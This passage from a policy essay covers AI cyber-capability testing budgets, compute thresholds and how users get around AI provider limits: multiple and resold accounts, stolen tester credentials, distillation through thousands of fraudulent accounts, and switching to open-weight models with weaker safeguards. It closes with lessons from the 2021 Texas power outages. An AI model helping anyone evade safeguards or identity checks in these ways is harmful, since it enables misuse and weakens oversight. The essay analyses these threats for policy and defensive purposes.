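Short runs would miss the long attack, even if the tester did thousands of them. Three long runs would usually miss the short task and give a poor estimate of how often the long attack works. If one of the three succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The mixed plan is less likely to overlook either ability, but it has about an even chance of missing each one.

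McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison on five tests outside hacking. They kept the total number of tokens the same and counted ten shorter runs as a success if any one of them was right.

| Test | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 66% | 72% |
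| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% |

Ten short runs did better on average than one long run, but most of the advantage was on questions that don't require a long sequence of actions. Someone who can't tell which of the ten answers is right would also gain less than the measured advantage. Newer models benefited less from extra runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, so a tester who split the computing budget in the way that suited last year's models could underestimate this year's.

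A tester can save tokens by stopping runs that are stuck. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. On the mathematics, programming and medical tests, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended this way, before using up their tokens.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. For example, ten runs at $60 each with three successes would cost $200 per success. This is a good measure of what an attack would cost a criminal, who has to pay for failures too. But the budget with the lowest cost per success may be too small to reveal the hardest attacks, which a government also needs to know about.

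### How much access outside testers get

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Twelve runs of median length would take about 185 hours if done one after another, nearly twice the four days available, so AISI must have run several at once. A task that needed a week of continuous work would not have fit, even with a larger budget. A short window also leaves little time to correct a setup error and start again. AISI published its results on December 1, two weeks after the release.

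The US order of June 2026 allows 30 days, which would make much longer runs possible. The two sets of Mythos Preview results suggest that testers also need access to later versions, because a developer could pass a test one month and release a noticeably stronger version the next.

Access without safeguards is as valuable to testers as time. A researcher with an ordinary account mostly measures how well the safeguards block requests, and learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. AISI had access without safeguards for the Astra models. Private testers can get early results too. Irregular worked with OpenAI on three sets of hacking tests, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in the newest set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular is less independent than AISI, a government institute, because it works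 with the developer, but both found a large jump between these two models.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They measured how often the model could turn a known flaw into a complete working exploit.

Tokens were probably a small part of the cost of testing Zero Energy. At the median costs, all 23 completed Astra runs would total about $6,700, which is little compared with the cost of five months of specialists' work. Broader tests cost more because they need many tasks and repeated attempts. Running AISI's set of 71 shorter hacking tasks five times each, at an average of about $10 per run, costs around $3,550 per model. If a tenfold larger budget raised the average cost tenfold, the set would cost $35,500 for every new model and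 every important update.

Developers can cover some of this cost. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised to set aside computing capacity for government testing and research. This helps a public institute with limited funds, but it also lets the company being tested influence how thorough the test is. Developers should agree on the amount before testing starts, and testers should publish the budget they used with the result.

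### Why training-compute thresholds miss this

Several laws decide which models need extra scrutiny by the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the main thresholds as of October 2025. The EU's AI Act used 10^25 FLOP, and California's AI safety law used 10^26 together with a company's revenue. A Biden administration executive order had also used 10^26 before the Trump administration rescinded it.

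A training threshold doesn't count the compute people use to run the model afterwards. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. Multiplying inference by 10,000 takes four such steps, so it would be equivalent to between 3^4 = 81 and 10^4 = 10,000 times more training. The model in the example would then perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. The low figure is above the EU's threshold and just below California's. But performance often stops improving after a few such steps, so the low end may be more realistic for many tasks.

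Ord doesn't conclude that governments should drop these thresholds. Models with more training can use extra inference compute too, and the strongest will probably still be those with large amounts of both. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or rely more on direct tests of ability. The EU's AI Office can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires developers to account for inference compute. California's law didn't allow a switch to capability tests.

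The US order of June 2026 bases its threshold on tests of hacking ability. Such a threshold is incomplete without a test budget, because the same model could fall below it at $10 a run and above it at $1,000. A better rule would set a success rate that triggers scrutiny for each of several spending levels. It would also require the tester to keep increasing the budget until the results levelled off or the money ran out, and to report which had happened.

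Inference scaling also makes rationing more important. If each task needs 100 times more compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord therefore expects people with more money to get better performance, even when everyone officially has the same model.

### What happens when costs fall

Zero Energy offers little support for Ord's suggestion that high running costs could delay the impact of very capable systems, giving governments time to study them first. At $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a human security tester's time. Some difficult tasks cost far less. In an AISI test described in ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved one in under 11 minutes for $1.73.

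The median cost of completing Zero Energy fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell by 64%, so almost all of the saving came from finishing sooner. If each new model brought the same reduction, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $600 three models later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows why governments should test with far more compute than most criminals can afford today, since an attack that is expensive now may soon be cheap.

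Lower costs also help testers, since the same money buys more and longer runs. But testers have to examine many abilities in every new model, while an attacker can concentrate on one target and needs to succeed only once. Defenders benefit most if they get the results early enough to fix their systems. For Zero Energy, that would have meant publishing at least a general warning before November 17, even if the full report had to wait.

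## Use outside the limits: multiple accounts, stolen credentials and downloadable models

People who reach a usage cap, can't afford a plan or get a refusal sometimes open more accounts, buy access from a reseller, use a stolen login or download an open-weight model. The provider still receives every request sent through extra accounts, resellers and stolen logins, though it may not know who sent them, but it receives none of the requests made to a downloaded model.

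### Why caps on each account have limited effect

Suppose a job needs T tokens and each account can use q tokens a week. With k accounts, it takes:

weeks = T/(kq)

Take a job of 1 billion tokens, a cap of 20 million tokens a week and a plan that costs $200 a month.

| Accounts | Time | Subscription fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 weeks | $2,400 |
| 12 | 4.2 weeks | $2,400 |
| 50 | 1 week | $10,000 |

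A user with twelve accounts can use as much in a month as one account allows in a year, for the same money. The usage cap limits only people who can't get a second account, so the barrier is the cost of each identity that the provider will accept.

Bans raise that cost. If an account lasts L weeks on average before the provider closes it, the job needs T/(qL) accounts, which cost cT/(qL) in total at c per identity. In the example, T/q is 50. If accounts last a week and a false identity costs $5, the total is $250. If the provider requires a photo ID and a live selfie, and each identity that passes costs $300, the total is $15,000. Closing accounts twice as fast doubles that to $30,000. These prices are invented, but the example shows that the effects of identity checks and quick bans multiply.

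An identity check also makes a ban last longer, because a new passport is much harder to get than a new email address. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it doesn't serve. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but an abuser who attracts no suspicion may never be checked.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

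Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, accuses Chinese companies of covertly distilling it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers:

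| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company. In June, Anthropic had told US lawmakers that Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

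Dividing exchanges by accounts and days shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot, over 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, over 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 |

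A few accounts may have been much busier than average, but 6 or 26 exchanges a day is ordinary use. Even an account averaging 857 might not stand out among those of programmers whose agents send requests all day. A cap low enough to stop Moonshot would have made Claude nearly useless to honest customers.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Some of the prompts looked harmless on their own, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic used technical details of the requests to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that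 model within 24 hours.

Bans alone worked less well. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together. It also summarises Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the answers less useful for copying.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made similar accusations against six companies: StepFun and five that are also in Anthropic's September report. The confirmation is only partly independent because Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities. The agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. That could make copying less useful, but a researcher flagged by mistake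 would unknowingly get worse answers, which users protested about when Fable 5 launched.

### What the accused companies and China replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

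China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless on September 9, the day before Anthropic published its second set of findings. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some US companies had distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's report contains no specific reply to the allegation of fake accounts, which distinguishes these campaigns from ordinary distillation.

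How much the copying helped is less clear. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable was available to the public for only three days in June before access resumed on July 1, and government testers were already assessing K3 in July. That left little time for Fable data to shape K3, though Moonshot could have copied older Claude models for much longer.

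佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that a Moonshot representative attributed K3's gains to the company's own architecture. 佘 also argues that Moonshot's release of the stronger K3.1 Pro in October, after Anthropic had tightened its defences, disproves the idea that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying. The release is evidence against the strongest version of that idea, but Moonshot could still have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected earlier.

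### Resale in countries without service

Many of these accounts belonged to resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". The resellers open accounts in countries that Anthropic serves and pass on requests from customers elsewhere. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with unrelated ones. The US agencies also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, so flat fees subsidise some heavy use by people the provider meant to exclude.

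Resale weakens monitoring without removing it. Classifiers still check each request, but the provider sees the reseller's identity attached to a mix of requests from different customers. Anthropic describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning such an account cuts off legitimate users along with criminals, and the provider may learn little about either group.

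Most of the excluded users are probably harmless. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But other users did serious harm, including a Chinese app studio that used resold access to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles.

Resellers' customers also take risks, because the reseller can read and sell their conversations. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers without telling them where the answers came from. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records of one person's movements. Because the records were passed to Claude, Anthropic saw misuse that it would otherwise have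 missed.

### Why a thief wants a trusted account

A stolen business account can be worth far more than a new one. Under Anthropic's monthly API spending caps, a key from a customer in the highest standard tier could allow as much use as 400 new accounts. The victim pays the bill, and the thief avoids any identity checks the victim has already passed.

Stolen accounts are more valuable when they belong to verified security testers, because Anthropic's safeguards block much less for them than for ordinary users. A thief with a tester's account can make many requests that would be blocked on an ordinary account unless the thief found a way past the safeguards. This is a good reason for the strict login rules that come with verified access.

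Help Net Security reported that Anthropic has seen misuse of stolen enterprise credentials. This misuse is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole customers' AI keys from business software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

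If the owner had replaced that key every seven days, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, the stolen copy would have stopped working within a week. But the thief could have stolen the replacement too if they still had access to the system where the owner kept it.

High usage limits matter more as attackers give longer jobs to AI agents, because an agent that searches networks for days needs much more capacity than someone who asks for help with a single program. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen criminals and individual activists work in the same way.

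None of the cyberattacks in the September report used Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and a thief who behaved like the account's owner would be the hardest to detect.

### Models that anyone can download

Running an open-weight model requires no account that a provider could cap or ban. These models are somewhat weaker than the best closed models, and several groups have measured the gap by how long ago the best closed models performed at the same level.

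| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The first two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The other rows come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed.

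The difference between three months and six or seven doesn't necessarily mean that open models are worse at hacking than at other work, because Epoch AI published its figure before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. But the gap in hacking may still be larger. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights.

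If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, one with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" on September 1, would appear in March or April 2027. Few people could run such a model at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. If stored as compactly as Kimi K2.6's, they would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent chips or pay a hosting company, and either supplier could check who they were.

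Scarce computing capacity therefore limits misuse of open models too, but only temporarily. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

### Prevention, delay and displacement

Some people have switched to other models after safeguards stopped them from using the strongest ones. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it judged to be weaker. A foreign scientist planning risky research on bird flu ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Switching to these models greatly reduced what the scientist gained, and Anthropic could still find the conversations.

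A strong enough open-weight model offers neither advantage. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, GLM-5.3 built its attacks from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

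*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June that freely available models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. The US government's testers at CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Anthropic also saw no attempts to copy Mythos, which the public can't use. The restrictions gave defenders several extra months, though open-source maintainers fixed few of the reported flaws in that time.

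Whether turning attackers away reduces harm depends on where they go next. It reduces the number of successful attacks if:

d·p_open < (1 − m)·p_closed

- d is the share of rejected attackers who switch to an open model.
- p_open is the chance that an attack with the open model succeeds.
- m is the share of attackers the provider would detect and stop if it served them.
- p_closed is the chance that an attack with the closed model succeeds if nobody stops it.

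Suppose 100 attackers want to use a closed model that would give each a 20% chance of success. If the provider serves them all and its monitoring stops 30, 14 of the remaining 70 succeed. If it turns them all away, 60 switch to an open model that gives each a 10% chance, and 6 succeed. But if the open model becomes just as good and all 100 switch, 20 succeed. Exclusion then does more harm than monitored access, because the provider can no longer stop any of them.

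A provider that refuses a dangerous request but keeps the user's account open avoids part of this problem, since it may still see what the user tries next. For the same reason, strict limits make most sense for abilities that open models don't yet have. Once open models have those abilities, the limits mostly burden honest users.

### Oversight of whoever runs the model

Governments could try to regulate how models are run as well as how they are trained. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to do so and sorted them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen have a commercial basis, meaning at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, though a regulator couldn't necessarily rely on it.

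Ansari then asked how well the methods would work against opponents with three levels of capability and in four roles: the model's developer, the company or agency that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. None of the methods was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such an operator controls the machines and the records, and can lie about which model is answering. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek have already lied to their own customers in this way.

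Retraining also defeats controls built into a model, so someone might be able to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro. Controls outside the model can survive, such as a proposal Ansari discusses that would require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who develop advanced AI. Extending this requirement to everyday use would be harder, because inference consists of huge numbers of small, automated requests rather than one large, long job like a training run.

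The count of fifteen makes the readiness ratings look more certain than they are. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person then rated a random seven of the 20. The two agreed exactly on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. With seven cases, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. The check didn't cover the finding about states, but that finding depends less on fine judgements, since an outside regulator has little ability to inspect computers that a hostile government controls.

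## Electricity: interruptible contracts, priority service and the Texas outages of 2021

Power companies were deciding who should go without a scarce service long before AI providers did. A grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment, because storage can cover only a small part of demand. When power stations fail, the grid operator may have only minutes to reduce consumption.

### Three ways to cut demand

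High prices help relieve a shortage. In a wholesale market, the price of power rises as spare capacity shrinks, which encourages generators to produce more and factories to use less. A household on a fixed rate pays the same price throughout, so the price gives it no reason to use less.

Operators also sign interruptible contracts, which pay customers to lose power before others do. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses versions that take effect within ten or thirty minutes. Another version disconnects customers automatically if the grid becomes unstable.

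The last resort is rotating outages. The operator orders local utilities to disconnect a share of their customers, and the utilities switch off one group of neighbourhoods after another so that nobody is without power for long. They spare the circuits that serve listed critical users, such as hospitals and police stations. Everyone else has the same chance of a blackout, however much they need the power.

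### The theory of priority service

In *Priority Service* (1987), the economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson proposed a menu of contracts in which customers who pay more get more reliable power during shortages. They wanted to ration power better than chance would, without asking utilities to judge each customer's needs. Customers reveal how much they need power by the contract they choose.

Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of power a day. For half of them, the unit is worth $10 more than the ordinary price, and for the other half it is worth $2 more. Capacity is 100 units on 80% of days and 60 units on the other 20%, when 40 customers go without.

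- Random cuts cost those customers an average of $6 each, or 40 × $6 = $240.
- Cutting only $2 customers costs 40 × $2 = $80.

The utility can't see who values power at $10, and anyone would claim to if it asked. So it sells priority service for a daily premium and cuts standard customers first. On a short day, the 50 priority customers take 50 units and leave 10 for the 50 standard customers:

standard reliability = 0.8 + 0.2 × (10/50) = 84%

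Priority service is 100% reliable, 16 percentage points more than service without priority. The added reliability is worth 0.16 × $10 = $1.60 a day to a customer in the first group and 0.16 × $2 = $0.32 a day to a customer in the second. If the daily premium is between $0.32 and $1.60, customers in the first group will buy priority service and those in the second won't.

Who gains depends on what happens to the premiums. The table gives each customer's average daily benefit if the premium is $1.

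| | $10 customer | $2 customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random cuts | $9.20 | $1.84 |
| Priority service, utility keeps the premiums | $9.00 | $1.68 |
| Priority service, utility shares them equally | $9.50 | $2.18 |

If the utility keeps the premiums, both groups are worse off than they were with random cuts. Better rationing saves $160 on one day in five, or $32 a day on average, but the utility collects $50 a day in premiums. The $10 customers still buy priority, because standard service would now leave them with only $8.40.

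Chao and Wilson found that priority service leaves nobody worse off than random rationing would if the seller refunds its excess revenue equally. Without that refund, according to *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (2023), a monopolist's priority service can hurt all of its customers even though it is more efficient.

A utility could also insure its customers against outages. If it owes $10 to each priority customer it cuts off and $2 to each standard one, it saves money by cutting off the standard customers first.

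Customers' choices also show what new capacity is worth. In the example, an extra unit would serve one more $2 customer on short days, a benefit of 0.2 × $2 = $0.40 a day. With random cuts, the same unit would seem to be worth 0.2 × $6 = $1.20 a day, so a utility that rations well needs to build less.

A few priority classes capture most of the gain. But Wilson (1989) added in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* that priority contracts are nearly as efficient as a market with constantly changing prices only if customers' preferences are stable. A customer who chose standard service in spring may need power far more during a winter storm.

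### What willingness to pay leaves out

Like the earlier argument for charging AI customers different prices, the theory assumes that the amount people will pay for something measures how much it matters. Estimates from Texas show that this assumption can fail badly. After the outages of February 2021, analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the value of lost power at $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households. A utility that ranked customers by these averages would cut power to every home before cutting it to any firm.

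The estimates appear in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint investigation by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. They exclude the deaths of at least 210 people during the cold spell, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

### Texas in February 2021

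The crisis began in the early hours of February 15. Extreme cold froze power stations and gas wells just as Texans turned up their heating. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, equal to nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:15 a.m. | ERCOT calls on about 850 megawatts of contracted cuts |
| 1:07 to 1:11 a.m. | It calls on more contracts, worth about 470 megawatts |
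| 1:20 a.m. | It orders the first 1,000 megawatts of outages for ordinary customers |
| 1:51 a.m. | The grid's frequency falls below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60 |
| 2:00 a.m. | Outages ordered reach 10,500 megawatts |
| 7:00 p.m. | Outages peak at 20,000 megawatts |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, another 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have lost power.

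ERCOT used the contracts in the intended order, but they covered only about 1,300 megawatts, or 7% of the eventual cuts. Nearly all the other cuts were to ordinary customers. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days.

The outages were supposed to rotate, but utilities had too few circuits to rotate among because they had to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic emergency cuts and also spare critical users. If, for example, critical users made up another 15% and 28% of demand had to be off at any time, the remaining 60% would be without power 28/60 = 47% of the time, compared with 28% if everyone took turns. Adding users to a protected list makes the outages longer for those who aren't on it.

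ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can also import at most 1,220 megawatts from neighbouring grids. Two adjoining grid operators together imported nearly 13,000 megawatts, and their power cuts peaked at 3,418 megawatts and lasted hours instead of days.

### The $9,000 price

While the outages spread, the wholesale price at times fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, thought this was absurd and ordered ERCOT to charge the maximum of $9,000. The commission wrote in its order that "Energy prices should reflect scarcity of the supply" (quoted in S&P Global, 2021). At the maximum price, the 50 kilowatt-hours a home might use on a cold day would cost $450 wholesale.

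The price had been too low partly because ERCOT's pricing system did not fully count disconnected customers as demand. ERCOT changed the calculation at 10:15 that night (ERCOT, 2021).

A safeguard against long periods of extreme prices also failed. Once generators had earned enough in a year, the price cap was supposed to drop to $2,000 or 50 times a natural gas price index, whichever was higher. With the index above 180, the reduced cap would have exceeded $9,000. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2021) suspended it, citing abnormal fuel prices.

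High prices could do little at that point, since frozen power stations couldn't produce more and disconnected customers were already using no power. ERCOT lifted its last outage order at 11:55 p.m. on February 17 but kept prices at the maximum for another 32 hours. The state's market monitor calculated that this added $16 billion in costs, S&P Global reported.

Texas has since limited how high such prices can go and how long they can last. The regulator lowered the cap to $5,000, according to E&E News' *Texas slaps down $9,000 power prices after blackout chaos*. The Texas Utilities Code's *Wholesale Pricing Procedures* now requires an emergency pricing programme to begin once prices have been at the cap for 12 hours within a day.

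### The gas sites missing from the list

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and many gas wells and processing plants run on electricity. Most of the gas production and processing sites the federal investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical users. When utilities cut power to these sites, gas production fell further, which left power stations with less fuel.

This feedback increases the cuts an operator needs. If each megawatt of cuts also removes *f* megawatts of generation, closing a shortfall of *S* takes:

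cuts = *S*/(1 − *f*)

With a shortfall of 10,000 megawatts and *f* = 0.2, the operator has to cut 12,500 megawatts. Disconnecting a single important site can even increase the shortage. For example, cutting off a gas plant that uses 5 megawatts but fuels 50 megawatts of generation adds 45 megawatts to the shortage.

Nobody knows the value of *f* in Texas, because storm damage cut power to gas sites at the same time as the ordered outages. Loss of power from either cause accounted for a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, while freezing weather accounted for more than half. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before the outage orders began, so the missing registrations made the crisis worse but didn't start it.

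Paperwork partly explains the gap. The form for requesting critical status excluded "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled its sites in a programme that paid them to shut down in an emergency. Gas pipelines did much better, mainly because their major facilities had backup power.

FERC and NERC recommended that utilities give gas companies criteria for identifying which gas sites are critical, and then protect those sites from outages. They also wanted grid operators to bar critical gas sites from programmes that pay customers to cut their power use. A Texas law of June 2021 required officials to map the state's electricity supply chain and update the map yearly. It also allows critical status only for gas sites that have prepared to operate in a weather emergency.

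### Senate Bill 6 and the largest users

Texas now expects huge new demand from data centres, including those that run AI models. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, gives ERCOT and local utilities three ways to reduce it:

- ERCOT will buy reductions from customers that use at least 75 megawatts, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when prices rise can't take part, so ERCOT doesn't pay for reductions it would get anyway.
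- Once ERCOT has used nearly all its market services, it may have utilities tell large new customers with substantial backup generators to run them or cut consumption.
- Customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets utilities cut them during outages. Critical industrial users and critical gas sites are exempt.

Utility Dive summarised the law as requiring data centres to accept cuts during outages. The law makes it possible for utilities to cut data centres before homes but doesn't require them to. A 1,000-megawatt AI campus that shut down on request would have covered ERCOT's first outage order in 2021, but covering the evening peak in outages would have taken twenty such campuses.

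Regulators are still working out the details. In June 2026 they approved rules for studying the first batch of large projects that want to connect (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). In July they adopted standards for keeping data centres connected through brief disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). That month they also let an AI data centre connect beside a wind farm on condition that it rapidly cut its power use in emergencies. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, thought this order could become a template for others.

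Texas energy agencies have since asked for more authority over data centres (Weber 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). In August Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre's request to connect and threatened to refuse to connect any that withheld information about their owners, finances or water use (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). But the connection standards that regulators adopted in September were softer than their March draft, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

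A power emergency in Texas could therefore quickly cause a shortage of inference compute. The provider's own rules would then determine which of its users lost service.

### Rules an AI provider could copy

AI providers already sell something like interruptible contracts, such as Google's half-price service on chips it can take back, and several sell priority processing. Customers can often choose a service level for each request, which largely solves Wilson's problem of changing needs. The terms described earlier don't combine these services into one public order of cuts. A provider could publish one like this:

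1. Pause the company's own less urgent experiments.
2. Delay batch jobs and other discounted work.
3. Pause long agent jobs that can resume later.
4. Move ordinary chats to a smaller model, and tell the user.
5. Limit listed critical users only if nothing else is left.

The critical list could include emergency services, hospitals that use a model in urgent care, and security teams responding to an attack. The gas sites show why a provider shouldn't rely only on customers to apply. It should also identify customers that others depend on, including the companies that supply its power and run its data centres. Its own engineers belong on the list if they use the model to repair the service, because cutting them off would prolong the shortage. The list should be short, and its members should have a fallback, as the Texas pipelines did.

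Monitoring should keep its computing capacity throughout a shortage. Efficient classifiers need only about 1% of the compute used to serve a model, so protecting them would take little capacity from customers. But a provider has to commit to this in advance, because customers wouldn't notice a skipped safety check the way Texas power station operators noticed the missing gas.

ERCOT underestimated scarcity in its pricing when it left out disconnected customers. An AI provider makes the same error if it counts only the tokens it processes, so it should also publish how many requests it delayed or refused. Emergency limits need a stated condition for ending. Anthropic's peak-hour rule had none and seems to have disappeared without a clear date.

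### Where electricity is a poor guide

Most model requests can be delayed, but a family in a freezing house needs heat immediately. Suppose the $2 customers in the earlier example are companies with documents to summarise, and each job is still worth $1.50 if it runs overnight. Delaying 40 of these jobs loses $20 of value, while cutting them off loses $80. A provider can also offer a weaker model, whereas a grid has no lower grade of electricity to send. Providers should therefore rarely need to cut customers off, except for live conversations and agents that need each answer before continuing.

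An overloaded AI service also fails less severely than a power grid. Requests queue and users wait, which gives the provider time to follow a published order of priority and explain any exceptions. The Texas grid operator had only nine minutes to prevent the whole grid from collapsing.

Utilities supply electricity regardless of what a customer plans to do with it, and they base critical status on how badly an outage would hurt people. AI providers also have to judge purpose, and they should keep that decision separate from priority. A hospital may deserve the last available chips, but its account should keep the usual safeguards against using the model for hacking, because a thief could steal the account.

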